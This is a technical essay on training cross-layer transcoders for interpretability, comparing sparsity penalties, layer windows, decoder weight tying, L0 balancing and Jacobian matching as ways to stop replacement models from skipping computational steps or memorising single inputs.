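Training can penalize a CLT's long-range writes, or limit writes to the next few layers, without removing its cross-layer decoders. Lange and colleagues suggested several such changes after finding shortcuts in their Boolean network, but had not yet tested them systematically. The usual sparsity penalty favors features that write to many layers, so an obvious first step is to remove that advantage. The simplest way to do this probably has little effect, because the tanh in the penalty cancels most of the change. Limiting the range has a more definite effect, but still allows shortcuts within that range.

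### The discount for writing to many layers

The CLT penalty depends on each feature's activation times the norm of all its decoder vectors, concatenated into one long vector. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers. The norm of the concatenated vector is

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+\dots+1^2}=\sqrt{N}$$

If $N$ separate features each write one of these vectors, their norms add up to $N$. For four layers, the penalty is 2 for the shared feature and 4 for the four separate features combined. For 25 layers, the penalties are 5 and 25.

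Once a feature is active, further writes are cheap. A fifth write raises the norm from 2 to $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$, so it costs 0.24, whereas a new feature would cost 1. Weak writes cost almost nothing. If a feature with norm $n$ gains a write of length $\varepsilon$ in another layer, its norm becomes

$$\sqrt{n^2+\varepsilon^2}\approx n+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}$$

With $n=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the increase is 0.0025. A separate feature making the same write would cost 0.1, or 40 times as much.

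The tanh, which caps each feature's cost at 1, makes the discount larger still.

TopK activation functions keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A CLT trained this way needs no sparsity penalty, so features aren't penalized for having extra decoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, extra decoders even raise a feature's score, which is its rectified pre-activation times the norm of its concatenated decoders. A feature that writes unit vectors to four layers scores twice as high as one that writes a unit vector to a single layer with the same pre-activation. This rule is reasonable because the first feature probably explains more of the network's activity, but it favors long-range writes instead of penalizing them.

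### Charging for each layer separately

Lange and colleagues proposed replacing the concatenated norm with a sum of separate norms, one for each layer the feature writes to:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\rVert^2}\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\rVert$$

The penalty for four unit writes is now 4, the same as for four features. A weak write of length $\varepsilon$ adds a penalty of $\varepsilon$, which pushes training to remove the write altogether if it does little to reduce the error. Lange and colleagues considered this the most promising near-term experiment because it does not change the architecture.

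The summed norm is older than the CLT. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* for crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose features read from and reconstruct several layers. They explained that the sum roughly measures the number of active feature-layer pairs. The concatenated norm is more efficient for limiting the number of active features in the whole model, and having few active features makes a CLT's graphs compact.

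Removing the discount doesn't give the faithful solution an advantage, though. The summed norm penalizes what a feature writes, regardless of the layer it reads from. In the Boolean network, a faithful CLT has one layer-1 feature that writes the final answer on the four true inputs. A shortcut could use four layer-0 features, one for each true input, to write the same answer. Only one of these would be active at a time, so the total penalty for writing the answer over all 16 inputs is 4 units in both solutions. The faithful solution uses fewer features, which might help it in a small dictionary, but CLTs usually have more features than they need.

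A penalty that increases with distance would break the tie. One version is

$$\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\big(1+\beta(\ell'-\ell)\big)\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\rVert$$

With $\beta>0$, the penalty for writing the answer from layer 0 is $4(1+\beta)$, while the penalty for writing it from layer 1 is still 4. However, a feature that several layers really do build together would incur the same extra penalty as a shortcut. No published work seems to have tested a distance-weighted penalty on a CLT.

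### Why one tanh cancels the change

These comparisons assume that the penalty is proportional to the norm, but in the CLT loss the norm is inside a tanh. If the sum replaces the concatenated norm inside the tanh, the penalty on a feature still can't exceed 1. The table gives the penalty for four unit writes when the activation and the constant $c$ are both 1.

| Form of the penalty | One shared feature | Four separate features |
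|---|---|---|
| Concatenated norm inside one tanh | 0.964 | 3.046 |
| Summed norms inside one tanh | 0.999 | 3.046 |
| A separate tanh for each layer | 3.046 | 3.046 |

Summing the norms raises the penalty on the shared feature by less than 4%, so it is still about a third of the alternative's. The penalty also barely discourages each individual write, because the slope of the tanh is about 0.0013 at a summed norm of 4, compared with 1 near zero. Features with the longest reach are furthest along the flat part of the curve, so the penalty has the least effect on the features it is meant to limit.

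To make every write count, the sum has to go outside the tanh:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell'}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

This form of the penalty approximately counts the layers to which each active feature writes. A feature that persists for 20 layers would incur about the same penalty as 20 separate features, removing most of CLTs' advantage over PLTs.

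Jakob Hansen, a practitioner, ran the only reported test of the summed norm on a CLT while training CLTs for Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Hansen didn't see much difference in how L0 varied across layers. The change widened the range of decoder norms, which made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to calibrate. So the sum was evidently inside the tanh, where, by the calculation above, its effect should be small.

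Hansen reported this result briefly and informally, without figures, and did not say which Qwen 3 model the experiment used. The finished CLTs in bluelightai's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* cover the base models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The spread of L0 is only an indirect sign of shortcuts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any missing steps reappeared. The result gives some reason to doubt the simplest fix, but almost no information about a separate tanh for each layer.

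The calibration problem may arise because summing the norms spreads the inputs to the tanh over a wider range. If a feature writes equally to 25 layers, the sum of its norms is five times its concatenated norm, whereas the two are equal for a feature that writes to one layer. A value of $c$ that suits short-range features therefore leaves long-range ones on the flat part of the tanh curve. A smaller $c$ moves the long-range features back to the steeper part but weakens the penalty on the others.

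Hansen suggested adding another loss term that penalises decoder norms directly. Such a term would also need some limit on the encoder. Otherwise, training could halve a feature's decoder vectors and double its activation, which would leave its output and the tanh penalty unchanged while halving the new term.

### Evidence from crosscoders

Crosscoders show the effect of summing decoder norms without a tanh, because their penalty is the activation times that sum. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained one on every layer of an 18-layer model and plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen features. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Many still had substantial norms in most or all layers, even though the penalty grows with the norm in each layer and has no cap.

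This doesn't apply directly to CLTs. A crosscoder of this kind reconstructs the residual stream, which carries a feature forward even if no later MLP writes it again. A CLT reconstructs only what each MLP adds, so there is less reason for its features to appear in every layer, and the same penalty might shorten their span across layers more than it does in the crosscoder.

In the same experiment, the loss included the summed norm, which counts a feature's writes to every layer. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as separate SAEs to reach the same score on this loss. When Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues instead counted each active feature once for the whole model, the crosscoder did much better than the SAEs. Much of the sparsity that makes cross-layer features attractive seems to depend on not counting each write separately.

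Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. Here the penalty sums decoder norms over models instead of layers. This sum encourages features that write to only one model, whereas a single norm over both models does not, according to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. A summed norm should similarly push a CLT feature that writes to many layers to write to fewer.

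But the penalty can also remove genuine writes. In comparisons of a base model with its chat version, most features that appeared exclusive to the chat model, judging by their decoder norms, were present in both at different strengths. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) addresses these errors, which the sparsity penalty causes. A CLT with summed norms could similarly lose a feature's weak but genuine contribution to a later layer. The graph would then show the feature's influence ending too early, or attribute its later effect to another feature.

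### Limiting how far a feature can write

A windowed CLT replaces the penalty with a fixed limit. Each feature writes to its own layer and the next few, and has no decoders beyond that. If the window covers $k$ layers, including the feature's own, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=\max(1,\,\ell-k+1)}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Setting $k=1$ gives PLTs, and setting $k$ to the number of layers gives a full CLT. Lange and colleagues expected a window of about five layers to prevent the worst failures, because many of the skipped steps they had seen involved long-range writes.

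The most certain benefit of limiting long-range writes is a smaller model. A full CLT on $n$ layers has $n(n+1)/2$ decoder matrices, one for each pair of source and destination layers, or 3,240 for 80 layers. Restricting each feature to a window of $k$ layers, starting with its own, reduces the count to $nk-k(k-1)/2$, or 390 when $k=5$. If the feature can write to five layers beyond its own, the count is 465.

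These decoder matrices take up most of a CLT's memory. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source training library, describes a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so each decoder matrix has about 134 million parameters. The 136 matrices together have about 18 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the language model. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. A five-layer window would leave 70 matrices, saving about half the decoder memory, compared with 88% in the 80-layer case.

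The training data would still have to include every layer's activations, which took up about 20 terabytes for the Llama run before compression and 4 afterwards. All layers would also still have to train together, because neighbouring windows overlap.

Sparse decoding, which processes only the decoder vectors of active features, removes much of the unnecessary arithmetic. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that it cut the time per step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds when training a CLT on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with 128 processors. A researcher who mainly wants faster training has less need for a window, but sparse decoding doesn't shrink the matrices held in memory.

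Whether windows improve faithfulness is much less certain. In the Boolean network, the shortcut runs from layer 0 to layer 1, so any window of two or more layers permits it. Only $k=1$ rules it out, but that removes cross-layer writes entirely. The same applies to any language-model computation whose steps fall in nearby layers.

Shortcuts can also form chains. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, one in each of 20 layers. If the relations are simple enough for single features to fit, a full CLT might represent the whole calculation with one feature at layer 1. With a five-layer window, it would need features at layers 1, 6, 11 and 16, and each could write five results while skipping the dependencies between them. The graph would show four steps instead of one, though the network performs 20, and researchers would have some intermediate features to test. But the positions of those features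 would depend on the window and might be unrelated to the natural stages of the calculation.

Features that really persist have to restart at the same intervals. Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features with PLTs. A full CLT needs one feature to represent this path, while a CLT with a five-layer window would need at least two. Representing a feature that persists through 80 layers would take 16. This increase is moderate, and probably acceptable if the limit also restored the Denmark step.

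Nobody seems to have published a test of a windowed CLT. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed restricting a feature's range as an open question in 2025, mainly as a way to save compute. In the nearest experiment, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues gave each crosscoder feature a window of $K$ layers to read and reconstruct, and varied $K$ from one layer to all 18. The loss changed roughly linearly with window size, so no small window captured most of the benefit. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller, unrestricted one that used the same compute.

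That result makes it less likely that windows save resources without a downside, although long reach may help CLTs less because they don't have to reconstruct everything the residual stream carries forward. It also means that researchers are unlikely to find a natural value of $k$ from the loss. They would have to choose one by cutting connections between layers in the original model and checking which window keeps the steps that matter.

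### Giving each feature one direction

Another way to shrink a CLT is to make its decoders share weights. Existing experiments use this as an engineering measure, but one version could also discourage shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Coding*, a Python library on PyPI for training CLTs, has an option called per-source tying, which makes features from one layer use the same decoder for every destination. A CLT for GPT-2 small then needs 12 decoder matrices instead of 78.

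With this restriction, a feature can write the same direction repeatedly, but it cannot write B in one layer and an unrelated C in the next. Amplification would still need only one feature. To copy a two-step calculation from layer 0, the CLT would need a second early feature for C, which the training objective would penalize about as much as the faithful layer-1 feature. The restriction therefore distinguishes repeated writing from transformation, which neither a window nor a distance penalty does.

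However, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues found that most crosscoder features changed direction substantially across layers, even where their decoders remained strong. A CLT with one fixed direction per feature would have to split such a feature into several or accept a larger error. To save compute, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that all features could share a learned linear map from each layer to the next. This map could follow changes in direction common to many features without giving each feature its own set of decoders. It might still turn some features into others, because a large matrix can store many separate associations.

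Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained a version with one shared decoder per feature. It needed learnable scales and offsets for each destination layer to work well, and even then it did no better on reconstruction error or replacement score than their other weight-tied design, the incremental CLT, in which a feature's activity accumulates over layers and all earlier contributions use the destination layer's decoder. The incremental CLT performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and about as well as full CLTs once they added a linear skip connection. None of these comparisons measured faithfulness, so the possible advantage of shared directions remains untested.

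### Evening out the number of active features

The last of these proposals acts on a symptom of shortcuts. In GPT-2 small, the CLT's first layer had far more active features than its later ones, so training could penalise large differences in L0 between layers. A simple version would add

$$\mu\sum_{\ell}\left(L_0^{\ell}-\bar{L}_0\right)^2$$

to the loss, where $\bar{L}_0$ is the average over layers. In practice, training would need a smooth approximation because L0 is a count.

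Lange and colleagues warned that a penalty pushing layers toward the same L0 could force a layer to use spurious features when it does very little. In their Boolean network, for example, on average one of the four layer-0 neurons is active on each input, while the layer-1 neuron is active on a quarter of inputs. The correct L0 profile is therefore 1 and 0.25, and pushing the two values together would make a faithful CLT worse. A CLT could also satisfy the penalty by adding features in late layers with decoders that are almost zero, which would raise L0 there without adding a step to the calculation.

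*Cross-Layer TopK* comes closest to testing this by comparing fixed and shared feature budgets. Giving every layer of Qwen3-8B exactly ten active features lowered the replacement score and raised FVU slightly on average, from 27.07% to 27.64%. The fixed budget did worse in the first 27 of the 36 layers and somewhat better in the last nine. The gap was largest in layer 1, at 2.0 points, and was 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19, where reconstruction was hardest. The experiment didn't measure whether the extra features in late layers corresponded to real steps.

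Most of the unevenness in the shared version reflected how hard each layer was to reconstruct, rather than shortcuts. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features a layer received correlated at 0.85 with how poorly ten features reconstructed it. The two ends of the network didn't fit this pattern. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Several other late layers also received few features, even though ten features of their own left about 25% of the variance unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes both departures to early features that can write to all later layers with little added penalty.

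A CLT with JumpReLU in the same study had an even wider range, from 1.35 to 28.49 active features per layer. Its sparsity penalty counted active features and ignored decoder norms. Repairing the norm can't help in that case, because the early feature's advantage comes from being counted once, however many layers it writes to. If L0 is used as a warning sign for shortcuts, the number of features each layer needs to reconstruct its own output would be a better baseline than an even profile. A late layer far below that number would be a good place to cut the connection and look for a missing step.

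## Does matching the Jacobian force the same mechanism?

Jacobian matching leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a loss term that penalises a replacement layer for responding to small input changes differently from the original layer. Olah proposed it for transcoders in 2025, after finding that it removed a datapoint feature from a one-layer toy model. In principle, it can also detect a skipped step, but only if the comparison covers each layer separately. Its main difficulty is that matching the Jacobian closely requires many active features, while the rest of the loss keeps their number low.

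### A transcoder that memorises one input

The original model in Olah's experiment computes the absolute value of every number in its input. Two ReLU neurons per dimension do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each $x_i$ has a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. A transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty learned almost exactly these neurons. A transcoder with a plain L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's activation, learned duplicates and was generally messier.

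Olah then replaced a fraction of the inputs with a single repeated point, $p = [1,1,1,0,0,\dots]$. In the original model, $p$ simply activates three separate neurons. The transcoder, however, learned a new feature that is active at $p$ and writes $p$:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x - b)$$

This is a datapoint feature, with a slope $s$ and a threshold set by $b$. In a run where $p$ made up 5% of the inputs, the features for the three dimensions involved also rotated so that they were inactive at $p$, because otherwise the output there would have been too large. For example, a feature that computes $x_1-(x_2+x_3)/2$ has an activation of 1 at $[1,0,0]$ and 0 at $p$, but 0.5 at $[1,1,0]$, where the correct feature would have 1. Memorising $p$ can therefore also distort the transcoder's feature activations on other inputs.

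To measure memorisation, Olah compared how much a feature $f$ writes along $p$ with how much it writes along any one of the three dimensions:

$$m(f,p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(y_f(p)\cdot\hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j\le 3}\, y_f(p)\cdot e_j\Big)$$

Here $y_f(p)$ is what the feature writes at $p$, $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ is the direction of dimension $j$. A feature that writes 1 to a single dimension scores 0, because $1/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.58$ is less than 1. A feature that writes $p$ scores $\sqrt{3}-1\approx 0.73$. Olah summed the scores over all features and called the measure crude.

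He varied both the share of repeated inputs and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that memorisation depended on their product, probably because memorising reduces the average penalty in proportion to both. At $p$, a faithful transcoder has three active features and the memorising one has one, so memorising lowers the penalty by about $2\lambda$ each time $p$ appears, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity coefficient. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the data, the average reduction is $2r\lambda$, and memorising lowers the total loss when this exceeds the added loss from the errors it causes elsewhere.

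Language models probably memorise some of their training data, and for that data a datapoint feature is an accurate description. We can't tell from the reconstruction error at $p$ whether the model memorised $p$, because the output is correct either way.

### The error in the derivatives

The derivatives at $p$ do separate them. Consider only the first three dimensions, so that $p = [1,1,1]$, and a single feature $\text{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$ that writes $p$. Since $p\cdot p=3$, its activation at $p$ is 1 and the output is exactly right, with one active feature instead of three. But the Jacobians are

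$$J_{\text{MLP}}(p)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{TC}}(p)=pp^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the original model, a small increase in $x_1$ raises only $y_1$. In the transcoder, it raises all three outputs. The Jacobian-matching loss is the squared Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the sum of its squared entries:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

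Six entries are wrong by 1, so the loss at $p$ is 6.

The loss depends on how narrowly the feature picks out $p$. The feature $\text{ReLU}(s\,p\cdot x-(3s-1))$ gives the right output at $p$ for every slope $s$, but its squared Jacobian error is $3-6s+9s^2$.

| Slope $s$ | Active when $x_1+x_2+x_3$ exceeds | Squared Jacobian error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 27 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 |

A feature that is active only very close to $p$ must rise steeply, so its error is large. With a slope of 1/3, the error falls to 2, but the feature is then active whenever the three entries have a positive sum, so it is no longer specific to $p$.

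No single feature can bring the error below 2. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions, and the 3×3 identity matrix has three, all equal to 1. One active feature contributes a rank-one matrix, which can reproduce at most one of these directions. The other two singular values leave an error of $1^2+1^2=2$. Three features that each read and write a different dimension have zero error.

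If the new term has a weight of $\gamma$, the feature with a slope of 1 adds $6\gamma$ to the loss at $p$ and removes about $2\lambda$. The faithful solution then has the lower loss at $p$ once $\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda/3$, or $\lambda$ for the shallowest slope. The share of repeated inputs does not affect this comparison because the penalty and the reduction both arise only at $p$. More repetition should therefore not bring the datapoint feature back.

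Olah added the loss to the run with 5% repeats, and the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three dimensions remained slightly rotated. He describes the work as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and doesn't present the loss as the ideal solution.

### Weights inside the Jacobian

A ReLU layer can be written as a sum over its neurons:

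$$f(x)=\sum_i d_i\,\text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Near a given input, each neuron is either off, in which case it contributes nothing, or on, in which case it contributes the linear function $d_i(e_i\cdot x+b_i)$. The derivative of that function is the outer product $d_ie_i^{\top}$, a matrix with one entry for every pair of output and input dimensions. The Jacobian is therefore

$$J(x)=\sum_{i\,\text{active}} d_i e_i^{\top}$$

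This sum depends on the layer's input and output weights but not on arbitrary choices in how the network stores them. Reordering the neurons does not change the sum, and neither does doubling $e_i$ and $b_i$ while halving $d_i$. Both changes would appear as differences in a direct comparison of weights. Olah calls the Jacobian a natural canonical form of the layer's parameters, and adds that how it varies across inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

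However, the Jacobian at one input doesn't determine the features. The identity matrix equals $q_1q_1^{\top}+q_2q_2^{\top}+q_3q_3^{\top}$ for any three perpendicular unit vectors, so a rotated set of features would match the Jacobian at $p$ just as well. Distinguishing between these sets requires other inputs. When only $x_1$ is nonzero, a feature aligned with the first dimension can produce the output alone, while a rotated set usually needs several features.

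### Estimating the loss with random vectors

Computing a full Jacobian for every token would be very expensive. The residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the Jacobian of each MLP has about 6.6 million entries. Olah instead multiplies the difference between the Jacobians, $M=J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}$, by a random vector $v$. If $v$ has length 1 and all directions in $K$ dimensions are equally likely, then

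$$K\,\mathbb{E}_v\lVert Mv\rVert_2^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[v^{\top}M^{\top}Mv\big]=\text{tr}(M^{\top}M)=\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

The middle step works because the average of $vv^{\top}$ is the identity matrix divided by $K$. In the three-dimensional example, a vector along $p$ gives an estimate of 12, and any vector perpendicular to $p$ gives 3. Averaging the estimates from one vector along $p$ and two perpendicular to it gives $(12+3+3)/3=6$, the correct value. Single estimates are noisy, but training averages over many of them.

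The product with $v$ never requires the matrix itself. For a ReLU transcoder,

$$J_{\text{TC}}\,v = W_{\text{dec}}\big(m\odot (W_{\text{enc}}v)\big)$$

where $m$ is 1 for active features and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. These are the same two matrix multiplications as in an ordinary pass through the transcoder. One random vector per token therefore costs roughly one extra pass through the transcoder and another through the MLP. Training also needs the MLP's weights, whereas an ordinary transcoder can train on stored activations alone.

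### Derivative matching in distillation

Jacobian matching is older than transcoders. Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. In *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained the student to match the teacher's derivatives as well as its outputs, and used random projections to reduce the computation. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on both their values and their derivatives.

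Their first experiments fitted networks to seven standard test functions from optimisation. Derivative matching greatly reduced the error on new points for six of them. On the seventh, Ackley's function, which has a very bumpy surface, the method did worse only when examples were scarce. They also distilled Atari-playing agents into smaller networks. With derivative matching, the copies chose actions more like the originals' on held-out episodes. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies a version of the method in which shallow networks are trained with only a few random projections of each gradient.

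Matching derivatives is closely related to matching outputs on noisy inputs, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) showed in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*. Let $T$ be the teacher, $S$ the student and $\xi$ Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\lVert T(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi)\rVert^2 \approx \lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\lVert J_T(x)-J_S(x)\rVert_F^2$$

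At $p+\xi$, the absolute-value model returns $p+\xi$, while the datapoint feature with slope 1 returns $p+p\,(p\cdot\xi)$. The average squared difference is $6\sigma^2$, consistent with the Jacobian error of 6.

This suggests a simpler way to train a transcoder, by adding noise to the MLP's input, running the MLP on the noisy input and fitting the transcoder to the result. This method needs no derivatives, and larger noise would also move some inputs across the points where neurons switch on. But random noise in 2,560 dimensions mostly moves activations in directions that real text never does. Srinivas and Fleuret note that researchers can choose the loss by choosing the kind of noise, so noise along the differences between real activations might work better for language models.

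A student that copies its teacher more closely might still rely on different evidence. Wu, Lubana and colleagues tested this in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2023), using photographs with two extra cues to the correct class, a picture of clothing beside the photograph and a patch of random pixels whose position depended on the class. They counted two models as sharing a mechanism if the same changes to the image left both models' predictions unaffected. For each loss, they trained students on all 49 pairings of seven teacher datasets with seven student datasets. The datasets differed in which cues predicted the class.

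Jacobian matching made students more likely to learn a cue found only in the teacher's data and less likely to learn one found only in their own. The effects were mostly subtle. Students' predictions also moved closer to the teacher's when both had trained on the same kind of data, but further away when the datasets differed. In another experiment, with bit strings, the teacher had learned a hard rule and the student's data also contained an easy cue. Jacobian matching helped the student learn the hard rule faster, but only if some examples lacked the easy cue. Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing from any of these results. They also define a mechanism in terms of which parts of the input matter, so a perfect score would not show that two models go through the same intermediate steps.

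Derivative matching may also fail to show which outputs depend on which inputs. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) trained MLPs to predict the next state in robot-control benchmarks and added losses on the true derivatives. Many of the true derivatives were zero, but the trained networks had far fewer near-zero derivatives. The threshold for near zero was strict, at one millionth. Still, a transcoder trained on the same kind of loss could keep many weak dependencies that the MLP lacks. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train for a sparse Jacobian instead of a matching one.

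### Comparing one layer at a time

Olah's model has a single layer, so his experiment doesn't show whether Jacobian matching restores a skipped step. We can work this out by hand for the Boolean network of Lange and colleagues, whose second layer computes $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$ from the first layer's results.

At the input a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, the derivatives of i with respect to a, b, c and d are (1, −1, 1, −1). The one-step formula that gives the right answer without e, f, g or h has the term $\text{ReLU}((a-b)+(c-d)-3)$ for this input, which has the same derivatives. The two also agree on the other three true inputs. On the 12 false inputs, all the derivatives are zero, using the convention that ReLU has a slope of zero at zero. A loss that compares derivatives of the final output with respect to the network's input would therefore be zero for the one-step formula, even though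 the formula omits half of the calculation.

Comparing Jacobians for the second layer alone gives a different result. On the true inputs, the original neuron responds equally to e, f, g and h, so the squared norm of its Jacobian is 4. The trained CLT had no active features in this layer, so its output there does not respond to the layer's input, and the squared error is 4. A PLT that computed i directly from a, b, c and d would have a squared error of 8, because it would miss the four directions the neuron responds to and respond to four others that do not affect the neuron. The error is zero only for a transcoder that responds to e, f, g and h as the neuron does.

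Comparing Jacobians layer by layer would penalise CLTs for a legitimate use of cross-layer features. If layers 5 and 6 build one feature in parallel, the MLP in layer 6 still responds to its own input, but a CLT that represents the whole feature in layer 5 has no such response in layer 6. The CLT would need a second feature to avoid the penalty, so Jacobian matching would push CLTs towards PLTs.

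### How many active features a match requires

Because the number of active features, $k$, limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, as Lindsey and colleagues noted, the Jacobian loss can't always reach zero. If the singular values of the MLP's Jacobian are $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, its smallest possible value is

$$\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$$

Activating one more feature lowers this minimum by $\sigma_{k+1}^2$ and adds about $\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty. The extra feature therefore lowers the weighted sum of these two terms only if $\gamma\sigma_{k+1}^2>\lambda$. A large Jacobian loss weight $\gamma$ will raise L0, while a small one will affect only the directions in which the MLP responds most.

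Some cut-off is desirable because of superposition. In Olah's example, a feature spread over ten neurons produces one large singular value, and the other things those neurons help represent produce nine small ones. The right ratio of $\lambda$ to $\gamma$ would place the cut-off between the large value and the small ones, but nobody knows where the small values begin in a real MLP. If the large value is 1 and the other nine are 0.3 each, a replacement that captures only the large one has a Jacobian alignment of $1/\sqrt{1+9\times0.3^2}\approx 0.74$, so a good replacement can have an alignment well below 1.

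Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the highest alignment that the rank limit allows:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le L_0}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}$$

They compared this ceiling with the alignment of six public transcoders for the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, using 64 short passages of web text. The transcoder with an alignment of about 0.3, for layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, had about 47 active features per token. After the best rescaling, a replacement can account for a share of the Jacobian's squared norm equal to the square of its alignment, so an alignment of 0.3 corresponds to only 9%.

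The baseline kept the MLP's own most active neurons, equal in number to the transcoder's active features. In late layers, the neurons' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher for all six transcoders and most of the way to the ceiling. Like a transcoder feature, each neuron contributes a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the transcoders' low scores. A Jacobian loss might close much of this gap without more active features.

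A transcoder can reach the maximum alignment score with the wrong features, which is a weakness of using the score as a target. In the three-dimensional example, the datapoint feature has an alignment of $1/\sqrt{3}\approx0.58$ with the true Jacobian, the maximum for one active feature. A correct feature that reads and writes only $x_1$ has the same alignment. The example is extreme because the identity matrix treats all directions alike.

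A few large entries can also dominate the score. In many layers of Gemma 3, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with the weights of a normalisation step and dominated the comparison, so Shabalin and Piotrowski rescaled the outputs to remove the effect. A loss on squared differences would have the same problem, because training would fit those few directions first.

### Features that manipulate the gradient

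A ReLU feature has the same derivative whether it is barely active or strongly active. A transcoder can therefore keep its datapoint feature and correct the Jacobian with other features that add almost nothing to the output. These other features have large weights and very negative biases. Olah compares the trick to gradient masking, a problem in adversarial attack research where models learn to manipulate their gradients.

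In the three-dimensional example, let $q$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $p$ and add this pair of features:

$$q\cdot\text{ReLU}\big(10\,p\cdot x+\tfrac12 q\cdot x-29.99\big),\qquad -q\cdot\text{ReLU}\big(10\,p\cdot x-\tfrac12 q\cdot x-29.99\big)$$

At $p$, both features in the pair have an activation of 0.01 and their outputs cancel, but their Jacobians add up to $qq^{\top}$. They are inactive on almost any other input. Two such pairs cover the two directions perpendicular to $p$, and a fifth feature, $-p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\tfrac23\,p\cdot x-1.99)$, reduces the response along $p$ to the right size. The Jacobian error at $p$ is now zero and the output is off by only 0.01 per dimension, but the transcoder still memorises $p$.

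Six features are active at $p$, twice as many as in the faithful solution. But when the constant $c$ in the tanh penalty is 1, their combined penalty is 1.00, compared with 2.28 for the faithful three, because the five extra features have small activations. Olah says that the tanh penalty helps considerably against this trick, since it is closer than L1 to counting active features. How much it helps depends on $c$. At $c=100$, the penalties are 4.99 for the six features and 3.00 for the faithful three. Even then, training could lower the penalty on the six by shrinking the extra activations further.

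He also proposes a counter-penalty on each feature's contribution to the Jacobian. The norm of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' norms, so the penalty is cheap to compute:

$$\sum_{i\,\text{active}}\lVert W_{\text{enc},i}\rVert\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert$$

At $p$, this sum is 3 for the faithful solution and about 74 for the manipulated one, mostly because each feature in the two pairs has an encoder norm of about 17. The counter-penalty doesn't replace the Jacobian loss, since the original datapoint feature alone also gives a sum of 3. Olah suggests the counter-penalty in case manipulation turns out to be a problem, but reports no experiment with it.

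### Thresholds and missing data

The Jacobian loss has little direct influence on when features become active. In the expression for $J_{\text{TC}}\,v$ above, $m$ is always 0 or 1, so a small change in a feature's bias usually leaves $m$ unchanged, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is zero. A feature that is wrongly inactive gets no gradient from the loss. With JumpReLU, the loss also doesn't capture the jump in a feature's output at its threshold, because the derivatives on either side don't include it. Transcoders therefore have to learn their thresholds from the reconstruction and sparsity terms.

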